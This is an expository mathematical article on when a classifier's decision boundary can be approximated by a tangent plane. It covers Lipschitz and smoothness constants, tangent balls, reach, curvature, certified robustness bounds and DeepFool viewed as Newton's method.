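# Smoothness and Lipschitz assumptions on decision boundaries, and when a local linear approximation is justified

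## What does it mean to replace a decision boundary by a plane?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes. A linear classifier's boundary is a plane, so most questions about it take only a line or two of algebra to answer. The boundary of a deep neural network can bend in thousands of dimensions, and no short formula describes it. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers therefore often replace the boundary near a chosen point with the plane tangent to it there. To justify this, they usually assume that the classifier's scores have a limited slope (a Lipschitz assumption) and that the slope changes only gradually (a smoothness assumption).

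### Scores, margins and boundaries

An input is a point x with d coordinates. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so d = 3,072. The classifier computes a score F_j(x) for every class j and outputs the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities without changing their order.

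Let c be the correct class of the input under study. The margin function is the score of c minus the best rival score:

f(x) = F_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of F_j(x)

The function f is positive where the classifier predicts the correct label and negative where it predicts another class. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0.

Conventions differ slightly between papers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses S = −f, so a positive value means a successful attack. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) takes one pair of classes at a time and defines the boundary as the set where their logits are equal. This removes the maximum, but parts of the set can lie where a third class has a higher logit than both, and the label doesn't change there. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*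 (2020), "margin" means the distance from an input to the boundary, whereas f is a difference of scores. The plane is largely used to convert between the two.

### What an attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) makes "resembles" precise by using the shortest vector r, measured by its Euclidean length ‖r‖, for which the model gives the original input x and x + r different labels.

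How an attacker finds the plane depends on the level of access. A white-box attacker has the full model and can compute the slope of f exactly by backpropagation. A score-based attacker can only send queries and read the scores, and has to estimate slopes from small differences between them. Changing one coordinate at a time would take d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for the small image above. A label-only attacker (NIST's term is "decision-based") sees only the predicted class, so in an untargeted attack each query returns just the sign of f.

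Far from the boundary those signs are useless, because every nearby point has the same label. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first, then take random steps of a small length δ, the probe radius, to see on which side they land. Queries are also limited. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and NIST reports that recent successful black-box attacks typically need under 1,000 queries. The coordinate-by-coordinate method would need more than that for a single slope estimate, so attacks depend heavily on assumptions about the boundary's shape.

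### Slope, bending and Taylor's bound

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and its length g is the rate of increase in that direction. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient changes with x. For the small image, it has about 9.4 million entries.

Two constants limit these quantities. The function f is K-Lipschitz if

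|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

so that moving one unit through input space changes the margin by at most K. For a differentiable function, as Garrigos and Gower (2023), in their *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove, this is the same as saying that the gradient's length never exceeds K. The function is L-smooth if its gradient obeys the same kind of limit:

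‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Where second derivatives exist, every eigenvalue of the Hessian then lies between −L and L.

A two-dimensional example is f(x) = x₂ − a·x₁² with a > 0. The boundary is the parabola x₂ = a·x₁², with the correct class above it. The gradient is (−2a·x₁, 1) and the Hessian has eigenvalues −2a and 0, so the gradient has Lipschitz constant L = 2a on the whole plane. The function f has no finite Lipschitz constant K on the whole plane, because its gradient is unbounded, but on the strip |x₁| ≤ r it has K = √(1 + 4a²r²). At the origin, the gradient norm is g = 1, and the plane that replaces the boundary is the tangent line x₂ = 0.

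Taylor's bound says how far f can stray from its linear approximation. If the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, then for every step v

|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v| ≤ (L/2)‖v‖².

The proof in *Convex Optimization* (2014) adds up the gradient along the straight segment from x to x + v:

f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·v = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tv) − ∇f(x)]·v dt

|right-hand side| ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖∇f(x + tv) − ∇f(x)‖ ‖v‖ dt ≤ ∫₀¹ L t ‖v‖² dt = (L/2)‖v‖².

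The bound does not require convexity, although it is widely used in convex optimisation. The gradient needs to be Lipschitz only on the segment between the two points, because the argument uses no other points. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) states the upper half of the bound for a gradient that is Lipschitz on an open convex set containing both points. This matters for neural networks, where a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs may be very large or may not exist. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume a Lipschitz gradient only within a ball around the original image.

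In the parabola example, the error can equal the bound. A step of length t from the origin along the horizontal axis changes f by −a·t², while the linear approximation predicts no change, so the error is a·t², which is exactly (L/2)t². A vertical step gives no error. L describes the worst direction, and the error may be much smaller in most directions.

For labels only the sign of f matters, and here the bound turns into a usable test. Whenever

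|f(x) + ∇f(x)·v| > (L/2)‖v‖²,

the true margin at x + v has the same sign as the linear prediction, so the plane puts that point on the correct side. If x lies on the boundary, the steps that pass this test fill two balls that touch the boundary at x, one from each side.

### What the plane is good for

Suppose for a moment that f really is linear. Then Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula gives the shortest way across the boundary outright:

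r = −f(x)·∇f(x)/g²

If we replace the decision boundary by a plane, the distance from x to the plane is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Under this approximation, a nearby point x + v has the same label as x if f(x) + ∇f(x)·v has the same sign as f(x). Both calculations use only the value and gradient of f at x, so they don't require a search through d dimensions.

For a network, the formula gives an estimate that can be corrected. DeepFool computes the step, moves, linearises f again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and need not find the smallest perturbation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later attack that also keeps every pixel within its permitted range when it projects onto the plane. The paper notes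 that the projected point lies on the true boundary only if the approximation holds in a large enough neighbourhood.

A single linear step can overshoot the boundary. For the parabola with a = 1/2, the point (1, 2) has f = 1.5 and gradient (−1, 1), so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The step ends at (1.75, 1.25), where f is about −0.28 rather than zero. The nearest boundary point is about 0.88 away from the starting point, so the linear estimate is a fifth too large.

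*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives |f(x)|/g as a lower bound on the smallest perturbation, assuming that the linear approximation is exact. For non-linear models, the paper offers this value only as a heuristic. The bound fails in the parabola example, where the true distance is smaller than |f(x)|/g. The same derivation covers other ways of measuring a perturbation, provided that g is the gradient's length in the matching (dual) norm. For example, if a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any one coordinate, g is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives.

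The linear approximation can fail even when the boundary is flat, because it depends on which function describes the boundary. The functions f, 2f and f³ have the same zeros and signs, so they share one boundary. Doubling f is harmless, since g and L both double. Cubing f makes the gradient vanish on the boundary, so it no longer defines a plane. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the gradient's length stays above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary.

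The distance estimate also depends on whether the margin is computed from logits or probabilities. If the logit difference m between two classes is exactly linear, the boundary is flat and the estimate |m|/‖∇m‖ is correct. Defining the margin instead as the difference between the two softmax probabilities, which equals tanh(m/2), leaves the boundary unchanged. But the probabilities flatten out as |m| grows, and the distance estimate becomes sinh(|m|)/‖∇m‖. At m = 5, where the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.3 per cent, this estimate is nearly fifteen times too large. So a flat boundary does not guarantee a good linear approximation to f away from that boundary.

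Even so, the linear picture caught on early. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* describes the hypothesis, found in the first papers on adversarial examples, that a deep network's boundary locally resembles that of a linear classifier. Supporters cited the success of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that linearises the network's training loss and takes one step. That success was evidence that the linear approximation often gives a useful direction for an attack. It was much weaker evidence that the boundary is flat, since an attack can succeed with a step far longer than the distance to the boundary.

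### Corners where the runner-up changes

With more than two classes, f can fail to be smooth even if every score is smooth. The culprit is the maximum over rivals. Suppose that the correct class has the score x₂ and its two rivals have the scores x₁ and −x₁. All three scores are linear, yet the margin is

f(x) = x₂ − |x₁|,

and the boundary is a V with its corner at the origin. To the right of the vertical axis the gradient is (−1, 1), to the left it is (1, 1). It jumps by 2 across an arbitrarily small gap, so no finite L exists on any region that straddles the axis. A bounded slope is no protection, since this f is Lipschitz with K = √2.

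Linearising f just to the right of the corner gives the tangent plane x₂ = x₁, which is a line in two dimensions. At the point (−0.1, 0), this linearisation predicts a margin of +0.1 and hence the correct class. The true margin is −0.1, because the second rival class now scores highest. At a tenth of the distance from the corner, both margins are ten times smaller, but the predicted label is still wrong. Under Taylor's bound, the error would shrink with the square of the distance, but at a corner it shrinks only in proportion to the distance.

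The damage is one-sided, however. Since f is the smallest of the differences F_c − F_j, it can never exceed the difference for the rival that was ahead at x. If each of these differences is L-smooth and x has a single runner-up, the upper half of Taylor's bound therefore survives:

f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + (L/2)‖v‖²

If an attacker makes the right-hand side negative, the result is an adversarial example regardless of the other classes' scores. But a linear prediction well above zero does not guarantee robustness, because another class's score may exceed the original class's somewhere along the perturbation.

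DeepFool handles the corners by giving each rival class its own plane and moving toward the nearest one, which may not belong to the current runner-up. For example, a rival that trails by 1, where the gradient of the score difference has length 1, is an estimated distance of 1 away, while a rival that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 4 is only 0.5 away. When the classifier is linear, these planes enclose the correct class's region in a polyhedron, and its edges are where two rivals tie with the correct class. Chen and colleagues restrict their convergence theorem to binary classification, where there is only one rival, so taking the maximum over rivals creates no corners. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, also have corners in the scores themselves.

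Even when a boundary has no corners, the plane becomes less accurate with distance. For the parabola with a = 1/2, suppose the horizontal axis is used to predict the label of every point on a circle centred on the origin, which lies on the boundary. It mislabels about 1.6 per cent of the points at radius 0.1, about 14 per cent at radius 1, and 36 per cent at radius 10. Doubling a would halve the radius at which each error rate occurs, so no single distance counts as "local" for every boundary. For a trained network, the analyst isn't given the value of a, which leaves open the distance at which the plane stops predicting the labels.

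## What does each assumption say about the boundary's shape?

For the parabola, the coefficient a determined how far from the origin the tangent line stayed useful. For a general margin function, that distance depends on g/L, the gradient norm at a boundary point divided by the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Neither K alone nor L alone determines such a distance, since with only one of them the boundary can have almost any shape.

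### A bounded slope allows any boundary

Take any closed set A and let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A. This function is 1-Lipschitz, as Dalphin (2015), in *Uniform ball property and existence of optimal shapes for a wide class*, notes. If a is the point of A nearest to y, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, A) ≤ ‖x − a‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − a‖ = ‖x − y‖ + d(y, A),

and x and y can swap places in the argument. Since d(x, A) is zero exactly on A, every closed set is the zero set of a function with K = 1.

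A decision boundary also has to separate two labels. Suppose the correct class occupies an open region Ω, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the edge of Ω, positive inside Ω and negative outside. A straight segment from an inside point to an outside point crosses the edge, so the two points' distances to the edge add up to at most the segment's length. Therefore, f is still 1-Lipschitz.

Now let Ω be the Koch snowflake. Its construction starts with an equilateral triangle, replaces the middle third of each side with two sides of a smaller triangle pointing outwards, and repeats this step forever. The edge has infinite length and no tangent at any point, yet it is the zero set of a margin function with K = 1. The slope of this function is 1 almost everywhere, so adding a lower limit on the slope wouldn't exclude this boundary. The edge can still be this rough because the gradient's direction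 can change abruptly between neighbouring points.

The Lipschitz constant K limits how close the boundary can come to an input with a given margin, because f can't fall to zero over a distance shorter than the margin divided by K. The value of K doesn't determine the boundary's shape, since f/1000 has the same boundary as f and a Lipschitz constant a thousand times smaller.

### Bounded second derivatives allow any boundary too

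For f(x) = x₁² − x₂², the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 everywhere, so L = 2 on the whole plane. The boundary consists of the lines x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, which cross at the origin. The gradient (2x₁, −2x₂) vanishes there, so the linear approximation at the origin gives a margin of zero for every step and assigns no labels. Zooming in doesn't help, because the crossing looks the same at every scale. Multiplying f by 0.001 reduces L to 0.002 but leaves the crossing where it was.

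Much worse boundaries are possible. According to a theorem of the mathematician Hassler Whitney, every closed set is the zero set of an infinitely differentiable function. The construction is short:

1. The complement of the closed set is open, so a countable collection of open balls B₁, B₂, … fills it exactly.
2. For each ball, choose a smooth bump that is positive inside the ball and zero elsewhere.
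3. Multiply the i-th bump by a constant so small that neither the bump nor any of its derivatives up to order i + 2 exceeds 2⁻ⁱ anywhere.
4. Add up the bumps. The sum converges together with all its derivatives, and it is zero exactly on the closed set.

We get two labels by taking one such function that is positive exactly on Ω and subtracting another that is positive exactly outside Ω and its edge. If Ω is the snowflake, the result is an infinitely differentiable margin function whose boundary has no tangent anywhere. The function's second derivatives are bounded, and multiplying the function by a small enough constant makes L as small as we like.

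The implicit function theorem implies that this function has a zero gradient at every boundary point. If f is continuously differentiable and its gradient at a boundary point is nonzero, the boundary in some neighborhood of that point is the graph of a continuously differentiable function over the tangent plane. The theorem in its usual form doesn't give the size of this neighborhood, but the constants g and L do.

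### Two balls that the boundary cannot enter

Let x be a boundary point with g > 0, and let n = ∇f(x)/g be the unit normal, which points into the correct class's region. Since f(x) = 0, the lower half of Taylor's bound is

f(x + v) ≥ g n·v − (L/2)‖v‖².

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖v‖² < 2(g/L) n·v. Write R = g/L and complete the square:

‖v − Rn‖² < R².

So f is positive throughout the open ball of radius R centred at x + Rn. The upper half of Taylor's bound likewise shows that f is negative throughout the open ball of radius R centred at x − Rn. The two balls touch at x, and the boundary can't enter either.

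The farthest point of each ball is 2R from x, so L has to hold out to that distance but no farther. For example, if f(x) = 1 − |x₁|, the correct class fills the slab between the walls x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. The Hessian is zero close to either wall, so measuring L only there would give an infinite R, but no ball with a radius above 1 fits inside the slab. The derivation fails because f has a kink halfway between the walls. The function 1 − x₁² describes the same slab without a kink. It has g = 2 at the walls and L = 2 everywhere, which gives R = 1, the largest radius that fits.

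The balls limit how far the boundary can depart from its tangent plane. Consider a boundary point at sideways distance t < R from x, measured along the plane, and at height s above or below it. To stay outside both balls, the part of the boundary that passes through x must satisfy

|s| ≤ R − √(R² − t²) ≈ t²/(2R).

At t = R/10, the boundary is at most 0.5 per cent of R away from the plane. At t = R/2, the exact limit is 13.4 per cent of R, while the approximation gives 12.5 per cent. Other parts of the boundary may lie beyond the balls, but at these values of t they are more than R away from the plane.

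By the same calculation, if an attacker tests labels at distance δ from x, the plane can mislabel only test points within δ²/(2R) of it.

The gradient also can't turn quickly. At distance s from x, it differs from its value at x by a vector of length at most Ls, so its direction differs by at most arcsin(s/R), or about 6 degrees at s = R/10 and 30 degrees at s = R/2. Within distance R of x, f therefore keeps increasing in the direction n, so any line parallel to n crosses the boundary at most once and the boundary doesn't fold back over itself. The implicit function theorem guarantees this near x, and here R gives an explicit radius.

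For the parabola with a = 1/2, L = 1 everywhere. At the boundary point (1, 1/2), g = √2, so R is about 1.41. The ball on the correct side has its centre at (0, 3/2) and touches the parabola again at (−1, 1/2), so no larger ball fits there. The circle that best matches the parabola's curvature at (1, 1/2) has a radius of 2.83, twice as large. R is smaller because the ball must also stay clear of the parabola's other arm.

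### Curvature at a single point

To isolate the bending at x, move the origin to x and turn the axes so that the last one points along n. By the implicit function theorem, the boundary near x has some height h(u) above the tangent plane, where u lists the d − 1 tangent coordinates, and f(u, h(u)) = 0 for all small u. Paiton and colleagues differentiate this equation twice to find the curvature. At the origin the first derivatives of h are zero, because the plane is tangent, and most terms drop out. What remains is

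∂²h/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ = −(1/g) ∂²f/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ.

The boundary's curvature in a tangent direction is the second derivative of the margin function f in that direction, divided by the slope of f perpendicular to the boundary. When f is steeper, a smaller shift in the boundary compensates for the same bend in f.

The same result holds without special axes. Let H be the Hessian at x and P = I − nnᵀ the matrix that removes the component of a vector along n. The principal curvatures κ are the eigenvalues of

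PHP/g

for the d − 1 eigenvectors in the tangent plane. The remaining eigenvector is n itself, whose eigenvalue of zero is not a curvature. With this sign, κ is positive where the boundary curves around the rival class. Paiton and colleagues' derivation has the opposite sign, and they argue that earlier measurements on networks got the formula wrong. They also warn of a numerical problem. Solving for h in the original pixel coordinates means dividing by one partial derivative of f, which may be close to zero, so they recommend rotating the coordinates first.

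We can check these formulas on a sphere. Let f(x) = ρ² − ‖x‖², so the correct class fills a ball of radius ρ. On the boundary, the gradient −2x has length g = 2ρ, and the Hessian is −2 times the identity. So PHP/g = −P/ρ, and all d − 1 principal curvatures equal −1/ρ. The minus sign means the boundary curves around the correct class. Since L = 2, R = g/L = ρ, and the tangent ball on the correct side is the whole correct region.

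For any unit vector u in the tangent plane, uᵀHu lies between −L and L. Dividing by g gives

|κ| ≤ L/g = 1/R,

so no radius of curvature at x can be smaller than R. The converse fails. The slab's walls are flat, with κ = 0, but R is 1 for the margin function 1 − x₁². Its only nonzero second derivative is in the direction n, and P removes it. Such a term changes how fast f grows on the way across the boundary, and the boundary itself doesn't bend. If an analyst knows only the curvatures at x, then, they know how the boundary starts to leave its tangent plane, but not how far the plane remains accurate or how close another part of the boundary lies.

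### Rescaling the margin

Multiplying f by any positive constant scales K, L and g by the same factor, so L/g and R stay the same. A value such as L = 50 is therefore uninformative about the boundary's shape without the value of g.

A more general change is to replace f by φ(f), where φ is smooth and increasing, φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) > 0. On the boundary, the new gradient is φ′(0)∇f and the new Hessian is

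φ′(0)H + φ″(0)g² nnᵀ.

The matrix P removes the second term because Pn = 0. The factor φ′(0) appears in both PHP and the gradient norm, so it cancels and every principal curvature stays the same. The curvatures must stay the same because they depend only on the boundary, which all these functions share.

The ratio L/g does not have this wider invariance. Suppose the difference between two logits is m = k·x₁, which has a flat boundary, L = 0 and infinite R. The softmax margin tanh(m/2) has slope k/2 at the boundary, and the Lipschitz constant of its gradient is about 0.19k², so R is about 2.6/k. For k = 10, the tangent balls have a radius of 0.26 even though the boundary is a plane. The guarantee is still true but very pessimistic. An analyst can use whichever function with the right signs gives the largest g/L, and here the logit difference is the better choice.

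### Reach and rolling balls

The tangent-ball condition can be stated without f, using the boundary's reach. In 1959 Herbert Federer defined the reach of a closed set as the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a single nearest point in it. A sphere of radius ρ has reach ρ, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. The slab's two walls together have reach 1, because points halfway between them are equally near to both. A V-shaped boundary has reach zero, because points on its axis just above the corner have a nearest point on each arm. *A note on subsets of positive reach* (2023) describes these subsets as a common generalisation of convex sets, whose reach is infinite, and surfaces whose tangent planes vary Lipschitz-continuously.

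Dalphin proves that this regularity is equivalent to a ball condition, in which every boundary point has two balls of radius ε touching it, one inside the region and one outside. The condition rules out corners, cuts and self-intersections. Henri Poincaré considered it in 1890, and Dalphin writes that its equivalence with smoothness had long circulated by word of mouth. *Optimal shape of stellarators for magnetic confinement fusion* (2021) relates the radius of the balls to the boundary's reach. If balls of radius h fit on both sides at every boundary point, the reach is at least h. Conversely, if a boundary has positive reach and zero volume, balls of every radius below the reach fit on both sides.

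If g/L is at least R₀ at every boundary point, and each L holds far enough from its point, the boundary's reach is at least R₀. This doesn't require second derivatives. The outline of a running track, two straight sides with semicircular ends of radius ρ, has a curvature that jumps between 0 and 1/ρ, but balls of radius ρ still fit on both sides at every point. Requiring balls on only one side would be too weak, as *Optimal Polynomial Admissible Meshes on Some Classes of Compact Subsets of R^d* (2013) points out. In a region made of two overlapping discs, every boundary point has an inner ball touching it, but the boundary has a sharp notch where the discs meet.

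The closest published relative of R = g/L comes from statistics. Walther (1997), in *Granulometric Smoothing*, studied how to estimate the region where a probability density exceeds a given level. He assumes that the density's gradient has length at least m and is k-Lipschitz on a bounded open set around the level surfaces in question. His Theorem 2 then states that a ball of radius m/k can roll freely along each of these surfaces, on both sides. The proof compares the gradients a and b at two points x and y of one surface. Their unit normals differ by

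‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖² = [‖a − b‖² − (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)²] / (‖a‖‖b‖) ≤ (k/m)²‖x − y‖²,

so the unit normal turns at a rate of at most k/m. Walther's Theorem 1 shows that this limit on turning is equivalent to rolling balls of radius m/k. *On the complements of union of open balls and related set classes* (2024) later connected his regions to Federer's definition by showing that, if they are path-connected, their reach is at least the rolling radius.

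Walther's m is a lower bound on the gradient's magnitude over the whole surface, so a single place with a weak gradient reduces the radius everywhere. The pointwise R uses g only at x, which is enough to linearise the boundary there. An attack that moves along the boundary needs a lower bound like m, and Chen and colleagues assume one of this kind.

The other difference is that Walther requires the Lipschitz condition for every pair of points in his open set, but not in the space between two parts of a surface. The pairs include points on opposite sides of such a gap. In the slab, the gradients at facing walls point in opposite directions and differ by at least 2m. The walls must therefore be at least 2m/k apart, which leaves just enough room for the ball.

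Walther gives the example of a density with three Gaussian bumps and finds that almost every level has a positive rolling radius. The exceptions are levels that pass through a point with zero gradient. At a saddle between two bumps, for example, the level curve crosses itself, as the boundary of x₁² − x₂² does.

### Weaker conditions in a theory of adversarial risk

Statisticians who study adversarial attacks can use much weaker assumptions. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) place theirs on the data instead of on a trained network. They assume that inputs lie in the unit cube and have a density between two positive constants. The function η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1, so the best possible classifier predicts 1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2. Its boundary is where η crosses 1/2, and η − 1/2 corresponds to f.

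Their smoothness condition gives each coordinate j its own exponent βⱼ, because image classifiers are more sensitive in some directions than in others. If βⱼ = 1, η is Lipschitz along coordinate j. If βⱼ = 2, the partial derivative of η in coordinate j is bounded and is itself Lipschitz along that coordinate. Exponents below 1 allow rougher functions. For example, if βⱼ = 1/2, a step of length t along coordinate j can change η by up to a constant times √t.

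Even with every exponent equal to 2, this assumption is weaker than an L-Lipschitz gradient, as Zhang and colleagues note, because it doesn't control the mixed second derivatives. For example, x₁x₂·log(x₁² + x₂²) has bounded second derivatives in x₁ alone and in x₂ alone, but its mixed derivative grows without limit near the origin, so no finite L works there.

In place of a positive gradient norm, the paper assumes a margin condition: the probability that η(X) lies within t of 1/2 is at most C·t^α, for some α > 0. A gradient with a positive lower limit near a boundary of finite area gives α = 1. But α = 1 doesn't guarantee a nonzero gradient everywhere. In three dimensions, measure y from the centre of the cube and let

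η = 1/2 + c(y₁² + y₂² − y₃²)

for a small c > 0, with inputs uniform over the cube. At each height y₃, the points where η is within t of 1/2 form a ring or disc of area at most 2πt/c, so the margin condition holds with α = 1. Every βⱼ can be 2, and the paper's other assumptions hold for suitable constants. The boundary is nonetheless a double cone, and at its tip the gradient is zero and there is no tangent plane.

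A Lipschitz function that changes by at most K per unit of distance can only go from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t across a band at least 2t/K wide. If it crosses 1/2 inside the cube, the probability in the margin condition can't shrink faster than t, so α can't exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues use these conditions to study how many inputs are exposed to an attack. They compare a classifier's error under attacks of length r with the best possible error without attacks. They prove that this excess is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that an input lies within r of a label change, and at least half that sum. If the boundary has rolling balls of a fixed radius, that probability is of order r for small r, because widening a region with such a boundary by r adds a volume of order r, a fact Walther's proofs use.

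Attacks can increase error more under the weaker conditions. Let β be the smallest of the exponents. When αβ > 1, the worst-case increase is still of order r. When αβ < 1, it rises to order r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), which is r^(3/4) for β = 1 and α = 1/2. Knowing η exactly does not remove this increase. The proof uses functions that cross 1/2 in about r^(−1/4) separate intervals, each about √r wide. A classifier must either ignore the small regions between the crossings, which lowers its accuracy, or keep them, which leaves inputs near their edges exposed. Requiring tangent balls of a fixed radius R would exclude these functions for small r, because parallel walls of the boundary would have to be at least 2R apart.

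## How far is an input from the boundary?

The tangent balls are built at a point on the boundary, but an attacker or defender usually starts with an input x away from the boundary, where the margin m = f(x) is positive. They want to know the distance r from x to the nearest boundary point. The linear estimate of r is m/g, where g is now the gradient norm at x. With K or L, an analyst can also prove bounds on r.

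### What a bounded slope guarantees

If y is a boundary point, then f(y) = 0, so

m = f(x) − f(y) ≤ K‖x − y‖, and therefore r ≥ m/K.

So no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label, which makes m/K a certified distance. The bound is exact when f is linear with slope K. K alone can't give an upper bound on the distance, because a constant function satisfies every Lipschitz condition and has no boundary.

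The Lipschitz constant K only needs to hold near x. For the parabola with a = 1/2, the slope within distance ρ of the point (1, 2) never exceeds √(1 + (1 + ρ)²), so the distance to the boundary is at least the smaller of ρ and 1.5/√(1 + (1 + ρ)²). The best choice of ρ gives a lower bound of 0.746, compared with a true distance of 0.88.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the version for many classes. Let K_j(ρ) be the largest gradient norm of the score difference F_c − F_j within distance ρ of x. Then

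r ≥ max over ρ > 0 of min{ ρ, min over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x))/K_j(ρ) }.

Each rival class has its own term, so corners where the runner-up changes don't invalidate the bound. The proof integrates gradients along a segment and needs continuously differentiable scores, while *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives a similar bound from Lipschitz continuity alone. Hein and Andriushchenko prefer local constants because an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. A global constant would then describe only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

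Sometimes the only constant available is K_F, the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The difference F_c − F_j is the inner product of that vector with a vector of length √2, which has a 1 for class c, a −1 for class j and zeros elsewhere. The margin therefore changes by at most √2·K_F per unit of distance, which gives the bound that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved:

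r ≥ m/(√2·K_F).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, extends this to other norms. If the same p-norm measures both inputs and scores, √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 when p = ∞ and only the largest coordinate change counts.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured how loose such certificates are on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope found near each input increased the estimated distance by only another factor of 1.13, and the perturbations that DeepFool found were still 1.82 times larger. The median certified distance was 0.012, compared with a median DeepFool perturbation of 0.97.

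Most of that gap arose because K is hard to compute for a deep network. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) points to a second cause, which would remain even if K were exact. K describes the worst case, in which the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. DeepFool may also account for part of the last factor, since its perturbations aren't necessarily the shortest.

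### What a bound on bending adds

If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, the slope can't jump from g to its maximum at once. For a step v of length t, the lower half of Taylor's bound gives

f(x + v) ≥ m − gt − (L/2)t².

The right-hand side stays positive until t reaches its positive root, so

r ≥ (√(g² + 2Lm) − g)/L.

For an upper bound, take a step of length t straight down the gradient. The upper half of Taylor's bound gives

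f(x − t∇f(x)/g) ≤ m − gt + (L/2)t².

The lowest value of the right-hand side is m − g²/(2L), so it reaches zero only if 2Lm ≤ g². In that case the step has met the boundary by the smaller root:

r ≤ (g − √(g² − 2Lm))/L.

We can rewrite the two bounds as

2m/(g + √(g² + 2Lm)) ≤ r ≤ 2m/(g + √(g² − 2Lm)).

The left denominator is at least 2g and the right one is at most 2g, so the linear estimate m/g always lies between the bounds. The first inequality requires L to hold only in the ball around x whose radius is the lower bound, and the second requires it only along the step.

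For m = 1 and g = 2, the linear estimate is 0.5. If L = 0.5, the true distance lies between 0.472 and 0.536. If L = 4, the lower bound drops to 0.366 and no upper bound follows, because 2Lm = 8 exceeds g² = 4. There may be no boundary at all, since the function 1 − 2x₁ + 2x₁² has these values of m, g and L at the origin but never falls below 1/2.

If we divide both bounds by m/g, they depend only on Lm/g²:

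| Lm/g² | Lower bound ÷ (m/g) | Upper bound ÷ (m/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.954 | 1.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.732 | none |
| 10 | 0.358 | none |
| 100 | 0.132 | none |

When the ratio Lm/g² is small, the linear estimate's relative error is at most about Lm/(2g²). This ratio is the linear estimate, m/g, divided by g/L, the shortest distance over which the gradient could fall to zero. An upper bound on r requires the linear estimate to be at most half that distance.

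No tighter bounds are possible from m, g and L alone. The functions m − gx₁ − (L/2)‖x‖² and m − gx₁ + (L/2)‖x‖² have spherical boundaries whose distances from the origin equal the lower and upper bounds, respectively.

The point (1, 2) above the parabola has m = 1.5, g = √2 and L = 1, so the ratio Lm/g² is 0.75. The lower bound on the distance is 0.82, which improves on the bound of 0.746 from the local slope. For the softmax margin at a logit difference of 5 with slope 1, the ratio is about 1,070, a clear sign that the linear approximation is unreliable there. The lower bound remains valid, giving 3.1 when the true distance is 5.

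The second-order lower bound is larger than m/K only when Lm < 2K(K − g). With m = 1, g = 2 and K = 3, for example, it is larger for any L below 6. With several classes, an analyst computes the bound for each rival class and keeps the smallest. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) similarly obtains certified distances from second-order information, using a curvature bound that it builds up layer by layer.

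### DeepFool as Newton's method

Boundary points are the solutions of f(x) = 0. Newton's method solves such an equation by replacing the function with its linear approximation at the current point, solving the resulting linear equation, and repeating from the new point. With one equation and d unknowns, the solutions of the linear equation form a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their two-class algorithm is a known variant of Newton's method, the normal flow method.

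The Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which goes back to Leonid Kantorovich's work in 1948, gives a condition for convergence that an analyst can check at the starting point. Here the length of the first step is m/g, and the Lipschitz constant of the derivative, divided by the derivative's size at the starting point, is L/g. The theorem requires their product, Lm/g², to be at most 1/2. The upper bound on r requires the same condition, and the theorem places a solution within that bound.

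A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Write q = Lm/g² and take one step of length m/g. The linear approximation predicts a margin of zero there, so by Taylor's bound the actual margin is at most (L/2)(m/g)² = qm/2 in size. The gradient norm is at least g − Lm/g = (1 − q)g. The ratio at the new point is therefore at most

q²/(2(1 − q)²).

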